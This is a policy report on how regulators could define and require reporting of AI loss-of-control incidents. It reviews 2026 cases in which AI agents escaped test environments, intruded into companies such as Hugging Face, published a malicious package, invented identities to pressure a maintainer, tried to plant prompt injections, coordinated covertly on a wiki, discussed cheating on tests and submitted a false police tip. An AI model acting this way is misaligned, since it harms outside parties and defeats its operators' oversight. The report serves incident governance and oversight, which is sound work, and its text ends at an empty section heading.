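# Treating AI loss-of-control incidents as critical safety events: how regulators can define, report and respond to them

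## What happened in 2026, and the terms needed

A loss-of-control incident occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the limits its operator set, without being told to. During 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed such incidents. In most of them, the system reached computers, websites or people unconnected to its task. No clear legal duty to report applied to most of the incidents, although California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and the EU AI Act has a category of "serious incident". Anyone who writes or revises such rules needs to know what happened in 2026 and needs consistent terms to describe it.

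### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier developers, the companies that train these models, by the computing power used in training and sometimes also by revenue. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once, each with its own task and its own record of actions.

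The operator is whoever is running the AI system at the time. This is often the developer, but it can be a customer or an outside evaluator. For example, AISI is the operator when it tests a model that Anthropic built. Internal use means that a developer runs a model inside the company, for training, testing or its own work, before or apart from public release. An affected party is a person or organisation outside the operator whose systems, data or decisions the AI system accessed or affected.

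An isolated test environment, or sandbox, is a set of computers that the operator separates from its other systems, and usually from the public internet, so that an agent can attempt dangerous tasks without affecting real systems. The degree of isolation varies. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident at Hugging Face describes an environment in which some workloads had no internet access, while others could browse or download software within limits. In the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately gave them internet access.

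Three of the cases below arose in cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, the operator tells an agent to break into a mock target to learn what a malicious user could do with the model. Operators commonly switch off the model's classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and outputs) because the filters would hide the ability they want to measure. Without these filters, the test's safety depends on confining the agent to the test environment.

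### Loss of control, misuse, attack and error

In a loss-of-control incident, nobody asked for the AI system's unacceptable conduct, whereas in misuse a person wants the harmful result and uses the system to get it. WDBO reported that Anthropic's researchers found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors, by "politically motivated individuals" and by state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. An affected party may be unable to tell misuse from loss of control. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced an intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who had set them running. It wrote of an "attacker", while the operator had the evidence that no human attacker existed.

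In an attack on an AI system, an outsider acts against the operator, for example by stealing a model or planting hidden instructions that manipulate it (prompt injection). The same event can be both an attack and a loss of control. During AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant such instructions where other automated systems might pick them up. This was a loss of control for AISI and would have been an attack on whoever ran those other systems. An ordinary wrong answer is neither, because the model takes no action beyond answering. In a copyright lawsuit, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a false author and title for a citation in an expert report, and the company's lawyer had to admit the error to the court (Fortune, 2025). Claude did its assigned task badly, and people passed the result on. If an agent had filed the document with the court on its own initiative, the filing would have been a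 more serious problem than the wrong title.

### Case 1: Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but from 8 July 2026 they reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they also entered Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it used only internally and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

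Two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July from its side of the attack.

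The harm was substantial but limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The agents also used an account at an organisation that OpenAI does not name for storage, and took over a computing container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

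Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's own infrastructure, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

### Case 2: Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the operator hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a mock network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that the exercise was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that agents had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

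The boundary is harder to identify here than in case 1, because nothing blocked the agents from the internet and the prompts did not limit where they could look for the flag. But the agents had no authority over the systems they entered, and the operator had meant the whole exercise to stay inside a simulation.

Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records.
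- In one run Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for roughly an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
- In one run an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

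Anthropic discovered all this itself by searching old transcripts after OpenAI had gone public. The two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brings the total to seven runs, the last of them from a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of some 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar or greater severity. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised that view after finding what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness in the models themselves.

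### Case 3: AISI's cyber tests

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find, for example, a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

No agent broke out of the sandbox, but some went beyond the scope of the exercise, part of which AISI had not written down. AISI provided internet access so that agents could download tools, but the instructions did not forbid them to use it for anything else or to deceive people. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving the change, which the maintainer refused to do. In another, an agent left public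 messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It adds that harm was narrowly avoided in several instances, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

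### Case 4: Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The apology does not establish what task the agent had, whether it reached anyone's health records or who first noticed the hack. A regulator would need to know all three before grading the case.

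### Case 5: DseWiki

Fortune (2026) reported that agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a private message board for about two months. They discussed ways to cheat in tests, which suggests they were being trained or evaluated. According to Business Today (2026), the agents had permission only to read from the internet. They exceeded that permission by writing to the wiki, which anyone may edit.

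Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. ICT Business, in *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, reported nearly 17,000, on a site that had seen about 20 in the previous ten years. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week after 16 June, according to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison.

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is partly circumstantial. About half of the message signatures suggested a link to the company, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft cloud infrastructure that it often uses. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. As for harm, the agents flooded the site with pages and made backup copies when a moderator began deleting them.

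That moderator had noticed the first pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, recognised the pages as the work of AI agents. They came across the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour.

### Case 6: the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip

On 18 July Claude submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved killings, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model interacted with randomly selected websites, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that,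 in a separate episode, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website.

Claude's instructions in the police case nearly covered what happened. They prohibited logging in to accounts, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything that could have destructive consequences, according to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. They did not expressly forbid submitting forms, so Claude had to interpret on its own whether a false tip to the police was "destructive".

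Little harm followed. The police site's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator, and the police found no sign of a breach. The visa applications were incomplete, and the State Department never processed them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. In October it disclosed these episodes and several others, including two in which its models obtained public data without paying the usual fee.

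### Case 7: Gemini and three companies

The last entry, which concerns Google's Gemini and three companies, gives only the incident's name. It does not include the task, any boundary crossed, any harm caused or who discovered it, so no conclusion can be drawn from it.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

Two of the cases include enough data to calculate a rate. The rate is about 8% of runs from AISI's figures and about 0.004% from Anthropic's July figures, nearly two thousand times lower, although Claude Mythos 5 appears in both. The gap reflects what each organisation counted more than how any model behaves. AISI counted the runs of one difficult exercise with the internet open. Anthropic counted every run in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress was still asking which models, periods and types of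 evaluation Anthropic's count covers.

Rates differ by model even within a single dataset. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%), since both of its actions came from the same run. The other five models took none. The runs and agents were also not independent of one another, so statistics that treat each run or agent as a separate trial would be misleading. Later agents in AISI's tests picked up what an earlier one had left behind, four of Anthropic's first six runs were repeats of the same evaluation, and the 700 agents at Hugging Face had been trading information on a shared board.

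The agents also ran under different conditions from those customers encounter. OpenAI's agents in case 1 ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that accompany its products. Anthropic's agents ran without classifiers and with an internet connection left on by mistake. AISI deliberately disabled the classifiers and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. Anthropic has since tested its safeguards and reports that the classifiers of one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the July incidents, and that a separate filter in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and METR's independent investigation will cover the incidents themselves.

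Anthropic has produced one set of true rates, by rebuilding the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and running several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Because the company designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, the rates don't directly measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

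The cases are still not reassuring. In September Anthropic judged that such conduct was unlikely where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Case 6, made public in October, does not fit that judgement well, because the model made a false statement to the police during a test that involved ordinary websites. The conduct was far milder and of a different kind, but the model had not been given the attack instruction that helps explain cases 1 to 3. The counts are also minimums, because they include only incidents that someone looked for and found. Anthropic's first search missed one that a later search caught. The cases do show that events of this type occur, and that the best-documented ones occurred in testing and internal use, where a rule covering only released products would have missed them.

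### The regulator's questions

A regulator who wants to deal with such events has eight questions to settle, and each answer constrains the next.

1. What counts as a loss-of-control incident? In cases 2, 3 and 6 the operator had never written down the exact limit that the agent overstepped.
2. Which incidents must someone report? AISI found no real-world harm in case 3, so a rule that waits for harm would pass over it.
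3. How severe is a given incident? A tip in a spam folder and an intrusion into live infrastructure cannot call for the same effort.
4. Who reports, to whom, by when and with what content? The developer, the evaluator and the affected party may each hold only part of the facts.
5. What should the operator and the authorities do in the first hours and days?
6. Who investigates the cause, and with what access to records, models and staff?
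7. How can the law encourage candid reports without protecting recklessness? Much of what is known about cases 2, 3 and 6 exists because the operator chose to publish it.
8. When may the operator restart the work it stopped, who checks that the correction holds, and how do other operators learn from it?

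## Defining a loss-of-control incident

Several official texts already define loss of control, but for different purposes. Some describe a disaster that governments should prepare for. Others describe an event that an engineer could log, which is the kind of definition a reporting law needs.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They found no agreed meaning of "loss of control". The works differ on how capable the AI system has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can regain control.

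The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, changed its definition in 2026, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order directs agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* report the guidance's central definition in matching words.

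| Text | Operative words | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | A catastrophe |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | A catastrophe |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A risk to assess in advance |
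| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US Senate, 2025 | "operates beyond the scope intended", plus six alternatives | Almost any departure from instructions, or only a harmful one |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight | An event |

### From catastrophe to event

In both editions of the International AI Safety Report, loss of control requires that an AI system operate outside anyone's control. Stix and colleagues point out that the 2025 wording leaves unclear whether a scenario counts if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty. The 2026 wording includes scenarios where recovery is possible at extreme cost. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition because he wants a term that covers only emergencies in which a government might have to shut down data centres, networks or power supplies. A regulator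 that used the same definition for mandatory reporting would receive no reports. Even the intrusion into Hugging Face falls outside it, because OpenAI contained the agents involved.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use slightly looser wording in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND. They describe situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, but still tie the term to "potentially catastrophic" consequences.

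The EU Code of Practice has the opposite problem. Stix and colleagues observe that loss of control, as the Code words it, arguably happens already. Their examples are an AI system that cheats to get a high test score and a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The difficulty is the word "reliably". Every current model sometimes disobeys, so nobody can direct any of them with complete reliability, and loss of control becomes an ongoing condition with no start date. This is harmless in the Code, which asks developers to assess and reduce a risk, but a developer could not use the same wording to decide when to report an incident.

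The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal lists seven kinds of conduct, including behaving contrary to instructions, altering safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The seventh is a catch-all for an AI system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If a court applied the requirement of harm to humanity only to the seventh item, a chatbot that ignored a request for short answers would qualify, because it had behaved "contrary to its instruction". A court could also read "otherwise" to mean that all seven kinds of conduct must harm humanity, which would exclude all of the 2026 cases.

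Under the federal guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. According to the National Law Review, the agencies contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The guidance's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and movement of physical machinery.

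This is the best starting point for a regulator. But the guidance is voluntary and states that it is not legal advice, so it could leave open questions that a statute would have to answer.

### State or outcome

Regulators can define a loss-of-control incident by the condition of the system or by the damage that follows. Aviation's international scheme for classifying accidents and incidents uses the condition for its category "loss of control in flight". Stix and colleagues, citing that scheme and several regulators, define the term as an aircraft's deviation from its intended flightpath. The category covers a high-altitude stall that the crew recovers from as well as a loss of control that ends in a crash, so investigators can learn from both.

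A regulator can copy aviation's decision to define loss of control without regard to the result, but not its wording. An aircraft has an intended flightpath before it takes off, while an operator may never have written down what its AI agent should and should not do. The meaning of "loss of control" also varies between industries. Stix and colleagues found that in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. They conclude that definitions from other industries are of limited help for AI, partly because those industries have not yet had to account for a system that itself drives the loss of control.

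Safety engineering gives a more general reason for the same choice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, to AI. In STPA, a "loss" is a real-world result that people want to prevent, and a "hazard" is a system state that can lead to one. Control is lost when the system leaves the bounds that keep it safe, whether or not a loss follows. The paper also records a less common view that losing control over an AI system is itself a harm. A definition based on the system's state is compatible with both views.

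The analysis proceeds in four steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure. A controller sends commands through an actuator to the process it controls, and learns through a sensor what the process is doing.
3. Identify the commands that would be unsafe, including commands that the controller fails to give.
4. Work out how each part of the loop could bring such a command about.

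The method identifies several faults in Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests (case 2). Anthropic, the controller, wrongly believed that the machines were offline. The prompt, part of the actuator, described a barrier that did not exist and gave no order to stay within one. The sensor was missing in practice, because nobody examined the transcripts for this conduct until OpenAI's disclosure. The faults at OpenAI (case 1) were different. The isolation failed, and the company's monitoring raised its alert eleven days later.

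Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developer trained it to. A definition should therefore not require a malfunction, let alone intent by the model. Their analysis so far covers a simple loop with a single controller, and they list systems of several agents as future work. It would need to be extended to explain what 1,200 agents did together at OpenAI.

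### What "uninstructed" means

The federal guidance defines an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This definition works well when an agent does something unrelated to its task, but less well in a cybersecurity evaluation, where the operator has told the agent to break into something. If Claude attacked the wrong network during an evaluation, Anthropic could say the attack was instructed because it had told Claude to attack a network.

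The definition should separate the goal an operator sets from the means an agent uses to reach it. An operator who tells an agent to find the flag in a capture-the-flag security exercise has not approved every method of finding it. Similarly, giving an agent access that lets it delete a database does not instruct it to do so.

Agents also give one another instructions. In AISI's tests (case 3), one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts. The federal wording doesn't settle whether an agent that follows another agent's suggestion has been instructed, because the other agent could perhaps be an "adversarial source". If it is, an operator could describe 699 of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as acting on instructions. A statute should say that a message from another agent counts as an instruction only where the operator set up that chain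 of command.

### Explicit and implicit limits

AISI gave its agents no rule against deceit because it had not expected to need one, according to Information Security Buzz. The agent that invented several identities to press a software maintainer therefore broke no written rule. By contrast, OpenAI said its own model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. If that is right, agents in a single exercise breached both explicit and implicit limits.

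If a rule counted only breaches of explicit limits, operators would know in advance what qualifies, and nobody could invent a limit after the event. But the rule would reward carelessness, because an operator that wrote fewer instructions would have fewer events counted as incidents. It would also have excluded the deceit in AISI's tests, which was the most serious conduct there.

Without a standard for implicit limits, however, disputes will be decided in hindsight. A statute can set that standard as whether a reasonable operator would have refused the action if it had been proposed beforehand. It can also list a few actions that no agent may take without authorization, such as accessing another company's computers. Finally, it can encourage operators to put limits in writing. The federal guidance already calls for them to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action.

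### How to judge "significant"

Some such filter is unavoidable because agents act so often. Lebanon24's Arabic news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 prompts. If one in a thousand of those commands went slightly beyond its task, this group of users alone would produce about 1,300 events a month.

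The test can use three features that are visible early and do not depend on luck: whether the action reached someone outside the operator, whether it disabled or deceived a safeguard or a human supervisor, and whether the operator can easily undo it. The second matters because it reduces the operator's ability to stop whatever comes next. Using the amount of damage instead would turn a definition based on the system's state back into one based on outcomes. Applying the three-part test still takes judgement, but two people with the same log should usually agree.

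### Hostile prompts

The federal guidance treats an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a backdoor (a hidden flaw that someone has deliberately put in the model), so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident under its definition. This is coherent, because an agency that wants to know how often agents depart from their task on their own needs to keep successful attacks out of its figures. The remedies also differ. After an attack, the operator has to close the route by which the instruction came in, but if nobody planted an instruction, it has to examine the model and how it trained and confined it.

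NIST may deal with the excluded events elsewhere. It is considering a two-part update of its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a second might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The updated guide does not exist yet, so a regulator drafting a law now would do better to cover both kinds of event and record them separately.

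### Training, testing and ordinary use

The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also help those who deploy them. The definition of a control incident contains no such restriction, and a statute should not add one, because an agent can cause the same loss in ordinary business use as in a test. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in ordinary use at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. In May, an agent doing a routine job found that its login details did not match and deleted the company's whole production database, including the backups.

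Whether small businesses should have to report such events is a separate matter. The definition only has to describe them correctly.

### One agent or many

The federal definition covers "one or more" agents, whereas the EU Code refers to "a model". The difference matters because agents can cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. Gruetzemacher gives the example of agents that begin to coordinate and compete for resources so fast that they exhaust electricity supplies or the money in a market before people can intervene. If each purchase were within its agent's limits, a definition that covered only individual agents would miss the incident.

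Incidents involving groups are also hard to count. AISI says its 19 unauthorised actions, most of them by one agent, fell into a few connected lines of behaviour between 25 and 28 July and were not 19 separate incidents. If a law does not define what counts as one incident, one operator may file one report and another nineteen for the same conduct.

### Near misses

According to the National Law Review's summary, the guidance's second definition covers events that did not become control incidents but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Failed attempts are difficult to classify, and a useful test is whether the operator or an outsider stopped the agent. If the operator's own filter stops an agent from leaving its test environment, the operator kept control and the event is a near miss. If an outsider stops it, as the software maintainer did by refusing the malicious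 code in AISI's tests, the agent had already left the operator's control and the event is an incident, even though the attempt failed.

### A model clause

The following draft makes these choices explicit.

> 1. A loss-of-control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take a significant action that their operator did not instruct, and the action either breaches a limit on their task, access or conduct, or weakens a person's ability to monitor, correct or stop them.
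> 2. An instruction to reach a goal is not an instruction to use every means of reaching it, and technical permission to take an action is not an instruction to take it. A message from another AI agent is an instruction only if the operator arranged for that agent to give it.
> 3. A limit may be written or implied. A limit is implied if a reasonable operator would have refused the action if asked beforehand. Unless instructed otherwise, an agent may not deceive a real person or make a false statement to a public authority. It may not enter or alter another party's systems without that party's permission.
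> 4. An action is significant if it (a) enters or alters a system outside the operator, or communicates with a person or organisation outside it; (b) disables, evades or misleads a safeguard or a human supervisor; or (c) destroys, alters or discloses data or property in a way that the operator cannot readily reverse.
> 5. An event can be an incident whether or not harm followed or the AI system malfunctioned, whether the system was in training, testing, internal use or public use, and whatever it believed about its surroundings. An action that stays inside a mock environment built to observe such actions is not an incident.
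> 6. If an outside party caused the action by planting instructions or tampering with the model, the event is a manipulated-agent incident and carries the same duties as a loss-of-control incident. The operator records the cause as uninstructed, manipulated or unknown, and corrects the record as evidence emerges.
> 7. Actions that share a target, method or channel of communication form one incident, even if several agents took them. They breach a limit if their combined effect does so.
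> 8. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses include attempts that the operator's own safeguard stopped and safeguard failures that no agent exploited.

The clause is deliberately broad. It would cover an agent that emails a client when its user asked only for a draft. But the clause only defines what an incident is. The duty to report can apply to a much smaller group of incidents, since requiring a report for every one would be absurd.

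### The clause applied to three cases

In the Hugging Face case (case 1), the agents crossed a written limit by breaking out of their isolation, and they entered another company's systems. OpenAI had asked them to exploit software, but under paragraph 2 that does not count as asking them to break into Hugging Face. Under paragraph 7, the work of 700 agents counts as one incident, which also includes the use of the Modal customer's container and of the account at an unnamed organisation.

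In Anthropic's tests (case 2), no written rule confined the search for the flag, so the classification depends on paragraph 3, and the real companies had given no permission. The four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 are the most debatable, because Anthropic had named a target and a real company happened to share the name. But the instruction concerned a fictional company, and a reasonable operator who learned that the target was real would have refused. Because the four runs share a target, they count as one incident. The malicious package, the mass scan and the January break-in bring the total to four, which matches Anthropic's count.

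**The police tip and the visa forms (case 6).** Claude's instructions prohibited "destructive" submissions but not forms in general. Nobody has to decide whether a false tip is destructive, because paragraph 3 forbids false statements to a public authority. The police spam filter caught the tip, but the event is still an incident rather than a near miss because the filter was not Anthropic's safeguard. The visa applications also count as an incident, provided nobody had asked for them. Both would rank at the bottom of any severity scale.

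### Three harder tests

The first is a model whose own operator has given it false information, as Anthropic did in case 2 by telling Claude that it had no internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says this is why Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise, but also describes a model that pursued its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Under paragraph 5, what the model believed does not matter, although one could fairly object that a model acting on false information from its operator is not out of control at all. There are two reasons for this rule. Belief is hard to establish, and Information Security Buzz reports that it was unclear whether AISI's agents had recognised that they were dealing with the real world. Also, if belief mattered, an operator could exempt all its tests by adding one sentence to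 the prompt. Meeting the definition establishes that control failed, but not whether the model or the operator was at fault.

The same paragraph excludes genuine simulations. Otherwise, useful safety research such as Anthropic's simulated rerun of the Mythos 5 scenario would produce many incidents in which nothing real had happened.

Vague instructions are harder to judge, because the operator may not have decided exactly what it wanted. The chief executive of PocketOS said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. Under paragraph 2, that permission was not an instruction, and a reasonable operator would have refused to delete the database together with its backups, so the event qualifies. If a user instead asks an agent to "clear out the old files" and it deletes one that the user wanted to keep, this is an ordinary error, because the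 agent's reading of the instruction was poor but possible. The reasonable-operator test will not end disagreement about cases between these two, but it directs attention to evidence that exists, namely the instruction, the permissions and what similar operators allow.

The third test is a web page with hidden text that instructs a visiting agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger. Under the federal definition, the agent has acted on instructions, so no control incident has occurred. Under paragraph 6, the same event is a manipulated-agent incident with the same duties. If another AI agent wrote the hidden text without being instructed to, as an agent in AISI's tests tried to do, the writing agent's operator has a loss-of-control incident and the visiting agent's operator has a manipulated-agent incident. The regulator needs both records to understand either incident.

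### If nobody yet knows the cause

If a definition depends on the absence of a hostile instruction, the operator may not know whether an incident meets it when the report is due. A BeyondTrust expert makes this objection to the federal exclusion in an article relayed by Lebanon24. He argues that during an incident the agent's intention is usually unknown, but the investigator has the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. The article is sponsored and BeyondTrust sells identity security, so this emphasis is unsurprising.

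ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop were concerned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may fail to capture a prompt injection. They added that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions.

The objection holds against any rule that uses the cause to decide whether an event counts. It is much weaker against the model clause, which treats the cause as an entry in the record. An operator can tell within hours that its agent entered another company's system, and can list the cause as "unknown" until it learns why. The drawback is that early figures will combine attacks with spontaneous behaviour, and some causes will remain "unknown" permanently. That is better than an operator delaying its report while it investigates whether a hacker was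 responsible.

### If excluding hostile prompts leaves victims uncovered

An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance covers incidents from the laboratories' side and neglects the organisations their agents reach. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. By his estimate, the true number is probably over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The first blind spot he names in the guidance is its exclusion of hostile prompts.

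His examples do not show that the exclusion did any damage. They include Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the State Department's visa forms, and no public account attributes those events to a hostile prompt. These organisations lacked guidance because the document was intended for those training or evaluating agents, and they were doing neither. They still had some recourse, because an intrusion by an agent is a cybersecurity incident for its victim, and the article advises victims to report it as one.

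The exclusion will matter more as businesses give agents access to email, payments and customer records, where strangers can plant instructions. A company whose data leaks through a supplier's agent needs to hear about it whether the agent misbehaved spontaneously or followed planted instructions, so paragraph 6 applies the same duties to both events. A regulator that wants figures on spontaneous behaviour alone can sort the records by cause.

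## Setting the threshold for a mandatory report

The model clause covers far more events than any authority could usefully review, so a reporting law needs a second, narrower test for the incidents that an operator must report. A harm threshold requires a report only once somebody has suffered injury or damage. A hazard threshold requires one when a safeguard fails or the danger rises, even if no harm follows. The state laws on frontier models rely mainly on harm, after legislators in California and New York narrowed drafts that had relied more on hazard.

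### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
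3. Loss of control of a frontier model occurs, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The enacted text requires both the harm and the conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's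 summary, *California's SB 53*, lists them as alternatives, which would make any escape from control a catastrophic risk. The summary also adds "major property damage" to the third kind of conduct, an addition the enacted text does not support.

The statute does not define "loss of control". This hardly matters at present under the third trigger, because the requirement of death or injury excludes nearly everything an AI agent is likely to do on a computer network. For example, an agent could destroy a company's records and backups without meeting that requirement.

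Only the fourth trigger applies without any harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents reached Hugging Face. That overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth trigger and covers only evaluations meant to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test measured hacking. The statute also requires the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if the duty to report began only at release.

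### How the harm requirement entered the laws

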